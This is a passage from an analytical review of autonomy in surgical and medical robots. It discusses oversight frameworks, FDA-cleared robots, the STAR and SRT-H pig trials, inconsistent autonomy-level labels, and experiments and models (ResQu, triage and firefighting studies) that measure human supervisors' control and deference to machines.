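*The Bot is Up!* (Jones and Bramstedt, 2026) is stricter. Jones is a paediatric surgeon, and Bramstedt heads bioethics at the drug company Roche, which also pays Jones for work on an ethics advisory group. They appeal to the precautionary principle, or "better safe than sorry", and propose rules they call the HOT-Bot framework, for humane, oversight and transparency. The oversight rules require that a surgeon be able to control, override or stop the robot "at all times". Manufacturers should say on the label that the robot needs a surgeon in the loop, and patients should learn about the AI and its risks before they consent. The framework is meant to prevent fully autonomous surgery "for now".

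Their rule conflicts with the emergency exception only over robots that nobody may stop. A robot that starts to treat a haemorrhage without permission still satisfies the rule if the surgeon can stop it at any moment. For robots that nobody may stop, the precautionary side has the better case until someone produces the evidence that the exception requires.

The rule is weaker on the conditions an override must meet. The suturing robot with the four-second window also lets the surgeon object to every stitch, so a manufacturer could claim that it complies. Jones and Bramstedt reasonably describe their framework as an ethical scaffold and not a set of engineering solutions, but a rule about overriding needs at least to mention time and information, because otherwise it permits the fire button. They also say that the surgeon remains ultimately accountable for the surgery and the use of the robot.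 It is fair to expect her to explain the leak to the patient, but not to blame her for a stitch she had no real chance to check.

A surgeon's mere presence can achieve little, as one of Jones and Bramstedt's fictional cases shows. A level 4 robot fails to detect a cancer beside the place where it is operating, while the surgeon is out of the loop. Six months later the patient has lost weight and is bleeding, and the tumour is much larger. Jones and Bramstedt attribute the delay in finding it partly to the surgeon's absence from the loop. But her presence would have helped only if the tumour had been visible on her screen and she had been looking for more than errors in the robot's work.

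They also consider a robot that detects the tumour but cannot decide what to do about it, and they recommend that developers give robots a way to signal uncertainty to the surgeon. This would direct her attention to where it is needed and could make supervision much easier on soft tissue. In the bowel operation, the robot could have sewn the routine stitches and paused at the doubtful ones for as long as she liked. But it would not have paused at the twelfth stitch if its software had rated that stitch as safe.

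## What medical robots decide for themselves in use and in trials

A robot that sews bowel by itself is still used only in the laboratory. In hospitals, surgeons directly control almost every surgical robot, and the exceptions each do one narrow job.

### Robots cleared in the United States

To count the exceptions, Lee and colleagues downloaded the FDA's decisions since January 2015 from two databases. One covers devices equivalent to something already on the market, and the other covers devices with no such predecessor. They added records from a third database that lists individual models. One researcher went through 37,981 records and read 6,445 documents in full. After grouping the versions of each machine, the team had 49 surgical robots.

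Forty-two of the robots were at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. According to Lee and colleagues, the FDA regards all of them as having no autonomy because, in its view, the surgeon directly and continuously controls the instruments. The surgeon does have this control over the 42 level 1 robots, but not over the TSolution One bone mill, which the FDA cleared in 2015.

Lee and colleagues see a trend towards greater autonomy, but their data hardly show one. Four of the 34 robots that first reached the market in 2015 or later were above level 1, compared with three of the 15 older ones. These numbers are tiny, and the older group is not a fair sample because it includes only machines whose makers obtained a further clearance during the search period. Still, two of the level 3 robots (for hair transplants and prostate biopsies) date from 2011, the third is the bone mill, and there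 were no others by December 2023.

The count also doesn't measure how well the robots work. Forty-four of the 49 went through the route for devices equivalent to existing ones, which relies mainly on non-clinical tests. Only 19 of the 49 had clinical test data, including all three at level 3. Three manufacturers advertised machine learning that their FDA summaries did not mention. One of them makes the hair-transplant robot, so part of what outsiders know about that robot's choices comes from its marketing. Lee and colleagues also counted models, not operations, so a da Vinci model that surgeons have used millions of times counts the same as a robot that hardly anyone has bought.

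The count stops at the end of 2023, and engineers and journalists mention only modest additions since then. Axel Krieger, a roboticist at Johns Hopkins University, said in the Science Friday radio interview *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the FDA had recently approved a camera that follows an operation by itself. He expected robots to take over suction and holding tissue in the next few years. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that the newest da Vinci gained European clearance in September 2026 for force feedback, which gives the surgeon more information but makes no decisions.

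### What the machines choose

Lee and colleagues left out machines that treat without an incision, including the CyberKnife, which aims radiation at tumours in the brain and spine under human supervision. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, considered it to have the most advanced autonomous capabilities of any surgical robot at the time. Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, describe several research machines that would not appear on any regulator's list. The table draws on their review and on Lee and colleagues.

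| Machine | What it senses | What it chooses | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSolution One, for hips and knees | The patient's anatomy, from scans; it cannot tell one tissue from another while cutting | A plan to fit the patient | Approve or change the plan, watch the cutter, stop it |
| ARTAS iX, for hair transplants | Each hair follicle and the patient's movements | The angle at which to take each follicle | Approve the plan and supervise |
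| AquaBeam, for the prostate | Camera and ultrasound images | Very little; its water jet follows a map | Complete the map, then supervise |
| Senhance, for abdominal surgery | Anatomy in the camera image and the surgeon's gaze | Where to point the camera | Move the instruments |
| Magnetic colonoscope (research) | The position and angle of its tip | How to move an outside magnet so that the tip bends backwards | Decide when to look backwards |
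| Inner-ear drill (research) | How close it is to the membrane behind the bone | When to stop | Aim the drill, then open the membrane with a knife |

These machines decide exactly where to cut or point and when to stop, but not whether the patient needs treatment. The bone mill has a good deal of choice when it plans but almost none when it cuts. It cannot distinguish bone from ligament, so a person has to keep the ligament out of its way.

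The colonoscope is a problem for one premise of the argument that ties responsibility to control, namely that a robot with functional autonomy makes choices the surgeon would otherwise have made herself. Working out how to move a magnet outside the body so that the tip bends the right way is very hard for a person, and nobody did it well before the software existed. The doctor who uses the software gives up little and gains a view of the colon that she would have struggled to get by hand. If the tip then injures the bowel, we should still ask what she could see and stop, but it would be misleading to say that the machine had taken a decision away from her.

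Robots outside the operating theatre show the same pattern so far. A dental robot at level 2 drills along a route the dentist has planned. A blood-drawing robot has to find a vein and choose where to insert the needle. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues put one such robot, the Veebot, at level 3 and date its launch to 2009. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* proposes ultrasound robots that could decide to repeat a scan, press harder, pause or ask for a human review, while the clinician interprets the images. According to the same review, most clinical robots still work in narrow settings, follow fixed behaviours or need close control by a clinician.

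### STAR and the pigs

The suturing robot STAR first sewed the bowels of living pigs in work published in 2016. *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery*, the paper on this work, claimed better outcomes than those of expert surgeons, both in removed tissue and in living animals. All four living pigs survived without complications, according to the trade site GlobalSpec.

People did more of the work than the word "autonomous" might suggest. Strickland reported in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* that people placed the fluorescent markers the robot followed, and that the researchers helped in about 40% of trials, for example by holding the thread. Saeidi and colleagues later reported that 57.8% of individual stitches needed no adjustment. Blake Hannaford, a roboticist who was not involved in the study, told Strickland that it was a breakthrough, and also pointed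 out that surgeons do much of this work in seconds with staplers.

The 2022 version operated through small incisions, where breathing moves the bowel and there is less room to see and reach. It worked as follows:

1. The robot tracks the markers and waits for a pause between breaths.
2. It calculates two rows of stitches, one evenly spaced and one with extra stitches at the corners, and discards any plan in which the tool would collide with the tissue.
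3. The operator picks one of the plans.
4. The robot places a stitch, waits while an assistant clears the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight.
5. It images the tissue again. If the tissue has moved more than three millimetres, it asks the operator to start and approve a new plan.

When a stitch missed, the operator had to notice, shift the tool slightly using the screen and repeat the stitch.

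On artificial bowel, STAR placed 83% of its 118 stitches correctly at the first attempt. It spaced them more evenly than four surgeons did with either ordinary keyhole instruments or a da Vinci. It took 55 minutes on average, about the same as keyhole surgery by hand but much longer than the surgeons' 32 minutes with the da Vinci.

In four living pigs, STAR needed more help. The operator adjusted 29 of 86 stitches, so only 66% were right first time. A surgeon who did the same operation by hand on a fifth pig repositioned the needle for 9 of 21 stitches, so STAR looks slightly better by this measure. But STAR took 62 minutes on average, while the surgeon took just under 26.

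The researchers also gave the robot less functional autonomy in live pigs than in the bench tests that produced the often-quoted 83%. In the pigs, they took the sensible precautions of fine-tuning its starting position, requiring a person to approve the firing of the needle, and reducing the number of plans and replanning steps.

A week later the researchers put the healed joins under pressure, up to 1.2 pounds per square inch. The surgeon's join and two of STAR's reached that limit, but STAR's other two gave way at 0.23 and 0.12. Saeidi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons at leak-free joining, and they note that its average agrees with their earlier results in open surgery. These figures are a poor basis for claiming a match, although with only one pig for comparison, nobody can say how often a surgeon's joins would have failed. The healing looked similar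 under the microscope in all five animals.

### SRT-H and the gallbladders

STAR followed rules that engineers wrote for one task. Krieger, who worked on STAR, later helped build a robot that learns by copying surgeons. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on eight gallbladders from dead pigs and report in *SRT-H* that it succeeded on all eight without human intervention.

Krieger told Science Friday that removing a gallbladder has about three large parts, and that this robot did the middle one. It had to find the artery and the bile duct, put three clips on each, and cut between the clips. The team divided this into 17 steps and recorded people using a da Vinci to perform them on 34 other pig gallbladders.

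*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a newsletter article, describes the two programs that control the robot. Every three seconds, a planning program processes the five latest camera images and produces a plain-language instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also checks whether something has gone wrong and, if so, issues a correction instead, such as an order to move the right arm to the right. The second program turns the instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement. The article adds that the robot paused for people to load new clips and change tools, which is normally a nurse's job.

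To teach the robot to recover, the team deliberately put its instruments in bad positions and recorded a person correcting them. Videos on the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), show the robot recovering. In one, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and the planner redirects it to a single tube. In another, it overshoots and tries again. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reports an average of six self-corrections per procedure, though each procedure was a third of an operation, not the full one described in the headline.

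The planner identified the right next step 97% of the time, correctly detected whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, and chose the right correction 70% of the time. If it had only one chance at each of the 17 steps, a 97% success rate would get it through all of them in about 60% of operations. Because it looks again every three seconds, it can often correct a poor choice, as long as the mistake is reversible. The robot can retry after a missed grasp but not after cutting the wrong duct.

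Eight operations is also a small sample, even though all eight succeeded. A robot that failed in one operation out of four would still complete eight in a row about one time in ten. To show with reasonable confidence that the failure rate was below 1%, the team would need roughly 300 operations without a failure. Surgeons in the United States remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, so if robots did this part of every operation, a 1% failure rate would mean about 7,000 failures a year.

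The comparison with human performance was smaller still and involved only one surgeon. The team altered the instruments so that they didn't clip or cut, which let the robot and the surgeon work on the same tissue. The robot's movements were shorter and smoother, but it was about 41% slower. Krieger said the team ran it slowly so that they could intervene if something happened.

STAR and SRT-H differ most in whether the operator or the robot catches mistakes. With STAR, the operator caught the 29 stitches that needed adjusting. SRT-H caught its own mistakes, about six per gallbladder, so it had taken over some of the monitoring as well as the choice of what to do next. A surgeon supervising a robot like SRT-H would still have to catch the mistakes that the robot misses, such as a neatly placed clip on the wrong tube. There may be fewer of these, but they are likely to be harder to spot.

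### Living animals and headlines in 2026

Krieger said in July 2025 that his team would next test its robot on living pigs, then run a first study in humans if it proved safe. A Chinese company, Shanghai MedBot, has since attracted attention for an autonomous operation. *No Hands on Deck*, an article by the law firm Mewburn Ellis, describes the company's pig trial as a proof of concept for dealing with blood flow and a moving patient. The company stressed that its system is not approved for human use and needs more testing. Nordqvist wrote in September 2026 that surgeons still control operations in hospitals.

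News reports can make medical robots seem more autonomous than they are. In July 2026, a team at the University of California San Diego reported that two humanoid robots had taken part in two operations in a preclinical trial. Surgeons controlled the robots remotely, so the robots had no more functional autonomy than an ordinary da Vinci. The university made the remote control clear in the title of its announcement, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*. The New York Sun's headline for Curl (2026), *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, suggests that the robots operated alone, although the article says directly below it that surgeons controlled them.

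### One machine, several levels

Specialists disagree about levels too, and by more than the difference in numbering between Yang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues can explain.

| Machine | Published levels |
|---|---|
| Bone mills | 0 for ROBODOC in 1992 and 2 in 2000 (Rivero-Moreno and colleagues); 2 for ROBODOC's milling (Ficuciello and colleagues); 3 for the TSolution One (Lee and colleagues); 4 for bone mills in general (*Surgery 4.0*) |
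| STAR in 2016 | 2 (Saeidi and colleagues); 3 (Rivero-Moreno and colleagues) |
| Da Vinci | 0 on its approval in 2000 and 2 for removing tongue tumours in 2005 (Rivero-Moreno and colleagues); 1 (Lee and colleagues) |

The da Vinci's rise to level 2 is hard to justify, because surgeons still moved its instruments in 2005, as they had in 2000. The disagreement about bone mills is easier to explain. Saeidi and colleagues describe two versions of the scale. In the original, the level depends on who makes the decisions, and a level 3 robot proposes strategies for a person to select or approve. In a later version, the level depends on how much of the operation the robot carries out. A robot that does most of a procedure is at level 3, and one that does a complete procedure from an approved plan is at level 4. A machine that cuts a whole cavity on its own therefore looks more autonomous in the later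 version, even if it decides very little while cutting.

*Surgery 4.0*, a review of operating-room technology, classes laser eye surgery as level 4. The surgeon sets the parameters and fixes the eye in place, then supervises while the lasers run a programmed sequence. By Yang and colleagues' definition, a level 4 robot makes medical decisions, and these lasers make none. *Surgery 4.0* says that the higher levels are not hypothetical, while Lee and colleagues report finding no level 4 robot, but they may differ only over what counts as level 4, not over what any existing machine does.

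SRT-H does not fit either version well. It chooses its next step without anyone's approval, which suggests a level above 3, but it performs one part of an operation that a person starts, which suggests level 2. Kim, Chen and colleagues call this "step-level autonomy" and do not assign it a level number in their summary.

Even a correct label can mislead readers about what a robot does. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* repeats the finding that 6% of cleared robots are at level 3, then describes them as capable of tasks such as suturing. The three level 3 robots that Lee and colleagues identified mill bone, take biopsies and harvest hair, and none of them sutures. The level 3 robots that suture are in laboratories, but the review's description implies that they are used in hospitals.

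A robot's autonomy level can mislead investigators after an injury. The Senhance is at level 2 partly because its camera can move by itself, but the surgeon moves its instruments, as she would with a level 1 robot. If an instrument tears a blood vessel, the camera's autonomy matters only if the camera was pointing the wrong way. The TMINI, a handheld tool for knee surgery, is also at level 2. It corrects for movements of the surgeon's hand, much like the tremor filters that Lee and colleagues place at level 1. Its higher level seems justified only because its correction also follows a surgical plan.

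A higher level of autonomy does not mean more danger. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure. A robot that harvests hair has a higher level than a da Vinci that a surgeon is using to remove a cancer, but a mistake with the da Vinci could be far worse.

These problems have already affected the ethics literature. Because Haltaufderheide and colleagues could not sort their 66 papers by level, nobody can use the collection to check whether arguments about responsibility hold at level 1 but fail at level 3. A reader who sees the word "autonomous" in one of the papers first needs to find out which machine it refers to.

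### From the laboratory to a hospital

The trials support one premise of the argument about control, that robots can make choices a surgeon would otherwise make. STAR chose where stitches could go, and SRT-H chose which step came next. It is much harder to learn from trials on pigs whether a surgeon who hands over those choices keeps enough control.

Nobody had to intervene in the eight gallbladder tests, so they provide no evidence about how well people would recognise that the robot had chosen the wrong tube or take over with the clips half placed. Krieger says that a surgeon could always stop the robot and finish by hand, which may be true, but these tests don't show it. STAR is more informative because its operator caught 29 faulty stitches, but we don't know how many faults the operator missed. The two joins that failed under pressure might have contained some, although a join can also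 fail when every stitch is good.

Mistakes also have less serious consequences on removed organs, which do not bleed or move with breathing, and no patient gets worse while a surgeon works out what has happened. The SRT-H team used red dye to imitate blood, and the robot coped with the changed appearance. But dye does not keep flowing as blood does from a cut artery, so the test checked whether the robot could still recognise what it saw, not whether anyone could rescue a patient in time.

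Laboratory researchers also have different duties from hospital staff. Researchers who helped to build a robot know its weaknesses and watch for them. A surgeon who buys it may have learned about it on a short course, and she has to explain its risks to a patient who can refuse. In a pig trial, there is no patient to give consent, and no hospital manager decides how many operations to fit into a day. If a stitch fails, the researchers record it as a result, and no one has to work out who should answer to a patient.

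Krieger hopes that robots will help with a growing number of operations, including those "later in the day, when the surgeon might get tired". The surgeon could watch the robot do part of the work and intervene if necessary. A tired surgeon may well clip an artery less accurately than SRT-H does, but may also be slower to notice that the robot is about to clip the wrong one.

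## Experiments and models that measure a human supervisor's control

A surgeon may have the final say over every stitch a robot places and still have almost no influence on where the stitches go. Researchers have tried to measure this influence with a mathematical model and simulated tasks. They have mostly tested students, health workers and volunteers at computer screens, rather than surgeons in operating theatres.

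### The supervisor's share of an outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a formula for the share of an outcome that comes from the person rather than the machine. They call this share causal responsibility and distinguish it from moral responsibility, liability and the duties of the person's role.

The formula uses *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain a result is, in units called bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for anything with two possible results, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has about 0.29 bits, because someone who always guesses heads will rarely be wrong.

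Suppose a machine gives advice Y and the surgeon then takes action X. Her share is:

H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

H(X) is the entropy of her actions for someone who doesn't know the advice, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains, on average, once that person knows it. If she always follows the advice, no uncertainty remains and her share is 0. If the advice doesn't help predict her actions, her share is 1. This simple version applies to a machine that only advises. In the general version, Y covers everything the machine sensed, worked out and chose, and X is replaced by what the person and the machine end up doing together.

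Take an invented robot that advises "stop" and "continue" equally often, and a surgeon who departs from either advice 5% of the time.

1. Her departures in the two directions balance, so she stops in half of all cases. The entropy of her actions is 1 bit.
2. Once we know the advice, her action is as predictable as the 95% coin. The remaining entropy is −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95) − (0.05 × log₂ 0.05), or about 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits.
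3. Her share is 0.29 ÷ 1, or about 0.29.

The share measures how unpredictable the surgeon's actions are to someone who knows the robot's advice, so it differs from the fraction of decisions in which she overruled the robot, which was 5%. If she departed from the advice 1% of the time, her share would be 0.08, and at 20% it would be 0.72. It reaches 1 at 50%, where her actions are unrelated to the advice, and then falls again. A surgeon who always did the opposite of the advice would score 0, because her actions would be perfectly predictable.

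### When the machine is better than its supervisor

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. The operator has some evidence of her own and can always overrule the weapon. They assumed she is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the weapon is, and considers each kind of mistake as serious as its designers do.

Under these assumptions, the operator's share depends mainly on whether she or the machine is better at telling targets from non-targets. The usual measure of this ability is *sensitivity*, the distance between the average readings for targets and non-targets divided by how much the readings scatter. If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice hers, her share falls below 20%, and at three times it is close to 0. If the machine has less than a third of her sensitivity, her share is close to 100%. When the two are equally good,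 her share is 40–60% if both are accurate and 60–80% if both are poor.

Even a supervisor with authority over the machine adds less as the machine improves, because a sensible person gives more weight to the better source of information. The same would be true of a surgeon whose robot was far better than she was at distinguishing the bile duct from an artery. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", and that a person may be unfairly blamed for outcomes to which she contributed very little.

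In the model, it makes no difference whether the machine waits for the operator's permission or goes ahead unless she stops it, because she has the same information and the same choice either way. The paper acknowledges that the model leaves out time. A surgeon with only four seconds to object to each stitch would be much better off if the robot waited for her approval.

### Agreeing for good reasons

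A supervisor with a low share can still have good control. One surgeon might examine every recommendation carefully, find the robot wrong once in a thousand times, and overrule it only then. Her share would be about 0.01. A second surgeon might approve everything without looking, but press the wrong button once in a thousand times, and his share would also be about 0.01. The first surgeon has the kind of control that theories of meaningful human control require, because she would have rejected any bad recommendation. The second doesn't, but the formula gives both about the same share because it uses only how often actions and advice go together.

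Douer and Meyer could reply that they measure a person's *unique* contribution, and that a surgeon who agrees with a nearly perfect robot adds little to the result. That is true, but they also offer the share as a measure of how meaningful her involvement is, on the premise that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility. Her involvement may be meaningful even when her share is small, just as a lifeguard who rescues nobody all summer may have watched the water properly every day.

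Douer and Meyer discuss an older measure that gives the careful surgeon a very different score. It sets a person's responsibility at 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make her action decisive. If a robot waits for the surgeon's permission to cut, her permission is already decisive, so N is 0 and her responsibility is 1, however rarely she refuses. Douer and Meyer set this measure aside partly because it applies to one known event, while designers need an average over many future ones. But blame for an injury concerns one known event, so an average share of responsibility is a poor guide to who should be blamed.

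In their 2024 paper on firefighting robots, Verhagen and colleagues suggest counting a supervisor's *hits* and *misses*. A supervisor scores a hit by intervening when the robot is about to make a decision it should have left to a person, and a miss by failing to intervene. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits and misses.

This measure can distinguish between supervisors who have the same ResQu score. Suppose the robot that advises "stop" or "continue" gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 40 are wrong. Two surgeons each overrule it 50 times, divided evenly between the two kinds of advice, so both have a responsibility share of 0.29. One catches 38 of the 40 mistakes, a hit rate of 95%, and overrules 12 good recommendations. The other catches 2, a hit rate of 5%, and overrules 48 good ones.

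Verhagen and colleagues discussed such measures with five experts on meaningful human control. Two thought that misses matter much more than unnecessary interventions. That seems right for responsibility, though in surgery an unnecessary interruption can also do harm. The experts also warned against inferring control from results, since a person in full control can make a bad decision. All five wanted to know why a supervisor had missed something. A supervisor who could not have noticed the problem is in a different position from one who was not paying attention, even if both have the same hit rate.

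### Students with a decision aid

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on students at Tel Aviv University. (A misprint in this paper's formula subtracts the wrong entropy, so the 2018 version is the one to use.) The students played factory inspectors who had to decide whether a rectangle on a screen stood for a good item or a defective one. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green signal showed how an automatic system had classified the item. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

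In the first test, 60 students each used two systems, with 100 items per system. The better system classified 87% of items correctly and the worse one 69%. The researchers adjusted how much the lengths overlapped to give half the students an equally easy task and the other half an equally hard one. In the second test, 30 students did the hard task with two very capable systems. One system matched the students' priorities. The other was strongly biased towards rejecting items, so it caught almost every defective one but also flagged 65% of the good ones.

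The researchers compared the share the model predicted for an ideal user, the share they measured from the students' choices, and the students' ratings of their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's task | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Worse | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Better | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Worse | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
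| Easy | Better | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard (second test) | Better, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second test) | Better, biased towards rejecting | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six rows, the predicted and measured shares have a correlation of 0.98, so the model ranks these arrangements well. It is much worse at predicting the size of the share when a weak judge uses a strong system. In that case, students contributed more than three times as much as predicted. This is also the combination most like an inexperienced supervisor with a very capable surgical robot.

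Despite their extra contribution, students with the hard task and the better system did worse than they would have by following every signal. According to Douer and Meyer, the students overestimated their own ability compared with the system's. A supervisor can therefore have a larger share in determining an outcome and make it worse, so a hospital should not maximise that share for its own sake.

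The biased system gave students more reason to rely on themselves. Its red signal was right only about half the time, and the students distrusted it by nearly the right amount. Its green signal was right 99% of the time, but they distrusted that too. A surgeon whose robot often stops unnecessarily might similarly learn to ignore its warnings, and then also distrust it when it signals that the way is clear.

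Students' sense of how much they had contributed rose and fell with the measured share, but it depended more on how good they thought the system was. Douer and Meyer call these ratings "subjective responsibility", although the questions were about use of the signals, reliance on them and how much the system had contributed, and did not mention responsibility. In a separate question, students rated whether a person with this system "remains responsible for the classification process". Students with the hard task gave the user of the better system an average of 4.3 out of 7 on that question, though they had rated their own contribution at only 2.5. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the answers suggest that people can feel they contributed little and still think the user is responsible.

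### Health workers in a simulated pandemic

Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, studied a task in which mistakes had more serious consequences, at least in the story. In November 2020, seven health professionals in the Netherlands decided whether to send imaginary patients in a pandemic to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. Four of the professionals had volunteered in triage, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals.

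Each participant sorted 16 patients alone and then a new set under each of three arrangements:

- The software gave advice and the participant decided.
- The software divided the patients between itself and the participant, who could change the division.
- The software decided about every patient, following priorities that the participant had given in a questionnaire, and the participant could only watch.

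The participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. Participants generally felt in control when the software only advised them. When they shared the patients with the software, most found it hard to keep an overview, because the software kept filling beds that they might need. When the software decided everything, they felt no control and little responsibility. Six of the seven liked this arrangement least, and the seventh liked it only if the human could overrule the software.

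The questionnaire was meant to give participants control in advance, much as a surgeon might decide which emergencies a robot may treat without permission, but none of them felt that it did. However, it had only four questions, about age, profession, sex and family, and the answers could change a patient's score by at most one point, while symptoms counted for up to three. People who write detailed rules for a robot and test them on many cases would have more control, and might reasonably feel that they do.

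In the interviews, many participants also said that when the software disagreed with them, they took this as a sign to change their minds. They assumed that its advice reflected what doctors in general would do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice was actually based on the choices of ten people with no medical expertise, who had sorted the patients without any shortage of beds. The software offered explanations that might have exposed this kind of problem, but hardly anyone had time to read them. One participant said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients.

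Seven participants are too few to show how common such reactions are. They all tried the arrangements in the same order, so practice and tiredness may have affected their opinions. They rated the task's realism at about 76 out of 100.

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) ran a quantitative experiment on the triage task with 21 participants who had no medical background. Each participant sorted patients alone first, then under three similar arrangements in random order, with three intensive-care beds and six ward beds for 16 patients. The researchers measured control in three ways: how much control participants felt they had, how well the decisions followed the triage guidelines, and how well the decisions matched the participant's own values.

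According to the study's summary, people could exercise more control when the software advised them or shared the patients with them. However, participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the arrangements, although the decisions' compliance with guidelines did. A medical expert judged 54% of all decisions compliant. Compliance was highest when the participant and the software shared the patients, and next highest when the software gave advice. When the software decided everything, compliance did not differ significantly from that of participants working alone.

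The guideline scores are an uncertain measure of anyone's control. When participants and the software shared the patients, the software made some of the good decisions. Participants also sometimes broke a guideline on purpose, such as by sending a very ill but otherwise fit patient to a ward to save an intensive-care bed for someone sicker. That decision lowered the score for that patient, but it arguably showed more control than following the guideline would have.

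The third measure, agreement between decisions and personal values, did not work. It was close to zero throughout, even when the software was following the values the participant had just given it. The researchers suspect that their questions about values were unsuitable.

### Firefighting with two robots

*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) combined several measures into one score for meaningful human control. In the experiment, 72 people, recruited from the researchers' university and personal contacts, searched a simulated burning building with a robot's help. Some choices were morally difficult, such as whether to send firefighters into danger to rescue a badly injured victim. The robot estimated how morally sensitive each choice was on a scale from 0 to 6 and left the most sensitive ones to the human. Participants could take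 a decision back from the robot or hand one to it.

Every participant worked with two robots. One left choices above 3.5 to the human, which came to 71% of decisions, and the other left only those above 5, which came to 19%. The researchers also divided participants into three groups. One received no extra explanation, another saw which facts had raised or lowered the robot's estimate, and the third saw the possible consequences of each option.

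The control score had five parts: how much control people felt, how well they knew the situation, how well they understood the robot, whether they intervened correctly, and how responsible they felt. The final score was the lowest of the five, on the reasoning that a supervisor who understands everything but cannot intervene is not in control.

People had significantly more control over the less autonomous robot by this measure, but the difference was modest and partly a product of the scoring. Participants lost points if they let the more autonomous robot make a choice that was too sensitive to leave to it. They could not make this mistake with the less autonomous robot, which left all such choices to them. Intervention was the lowest of the five parts in 19% of scores for the more autonomous robot, compared with 1% for the other.

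The explanations made no significant difference to the control score, but people who saw the possible consequences took more decisions back from the robots, especially from the more autonomous one when the choice was very sensitive.

Two other results seem more useful for surgery. People's understanding of the robot limited their control most often, and was the lowest of the five parts in 39% of cases. A better stop button would not have helped these people, though training might have. Only 53% of participants noticed any difference between the robots, although one had left people almost four times as many decisions as the other. A surgeon who moves between two robots, or whose robot receives a software update, might not notice that she is deciding less than before, and then she could not adjust her supervision.

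### Clinicians and machine advice

Studies differ on how readily clinicians defer to a machine. In the experiments in *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians at every level of expertise often failed to reject inaccurate diagnostic advice. Whether they thought the advice came from an AI system or a person made little difference, so the problem may be a general tendency to agree with advice rather than a special trust in machines. Physicians with less expertise in the task agreed more often. A student thesis, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, similarly found that participants in a pandemic triage task were not resilient to a biased adviser's bias.

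Changing one's mind after advice can also be right. In a 2025 trial, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, only 12% of physicians initially answered a triage question correctly (give full-dose aspirin and refer the patient to the emergency department). Another 26% would have started a daily low dose and seen the patient again in a week. Many of the improvements after AI assistance were on this question. If a physician corrects a dangerous answer because the software's output reveals something she missed, she has in a sense deferred to it, but she keeps control if she understands the reason.

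Laypeople in another 2025 study, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, were harder to mislead. They frequently ignored incorrect recommendations about what care to seek, especially from ChatGPT. A good symptom-checking app made their decisions more accurate, but ChatGPT did not. No single rate of deference fits all these results, and we should be careful about applying any of them to surgeons. A surgeon who rejects what a robot is doing may have to interrupt a movement already under way and then continue the operation herself, while someone who rejects written advice can simply choose another answer.

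### Noticing rare mistakes and taking over

Douer and Meyer tested how students weigh advice, which is a different task from staying alert for a rare mistake. In their tests, 40% of the items were defective, and students learned after every answer whether they had been right. They kept each block to 50 items to prevent fatigue. These choices were sensible for testing their model, but they removed the conditions that would make a reliable robot hard to supervise. A surgeon supervising such a robot might watch hundreds of good stitches before a bad one, and learn about the bad one only when the patient falls ill days later.

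None of these experiments had a surgeon take over from a robot partway through an operation. The pig trials of the suturing robot STAR came closer, because the operator corrected misplaced stitches.

A surgical simulator could provide those figures without endangering anyone. Surgeons could supervise a simulated robot through many routine steps while researchers inserted a few faults at unpredictable moments, such as a clip moving towards the wrong duct. The researchers would record when each fault became visible, when the surgeon reacted and when the damage became irreversible. They would also need to count unnecessary stops, because a surgeon could catch most faults by stopping the robot very often, but the operation would then take too long. After each inserted fault, the surgeon would complete the step by hand, and the researchers could compare the result with the work of a surgeon who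 had operated by hand throughout.

Failure in such a test would be more informative than success. If rested surgeons who know that researchers are watching still cannot stop the clip in time, a hospital has little reason to expect better from a tired surgeon with a real patient. If they do stop it, that may be because they were expecting a fault. Researchers could reduce this problem by making faults rarer, but they would then need many more hours of supervision to observe enough of them. With one fault in every 20 simulated operations, for example, they would need about 2,000 operations to observe 100 attempts at taking over.

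## Surveys of whom people hold responsible when a medical robot does harm

When a surgeon fails to stop a robot in time, the patient, colleagues and perhaps a jury will judge her, usually knowing much less than she did about what she could see and do. Researchers study such judgements mainly by asking participants to read a vignette, a short invented story about an accident, and say who was responsible.

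### Five invented operations

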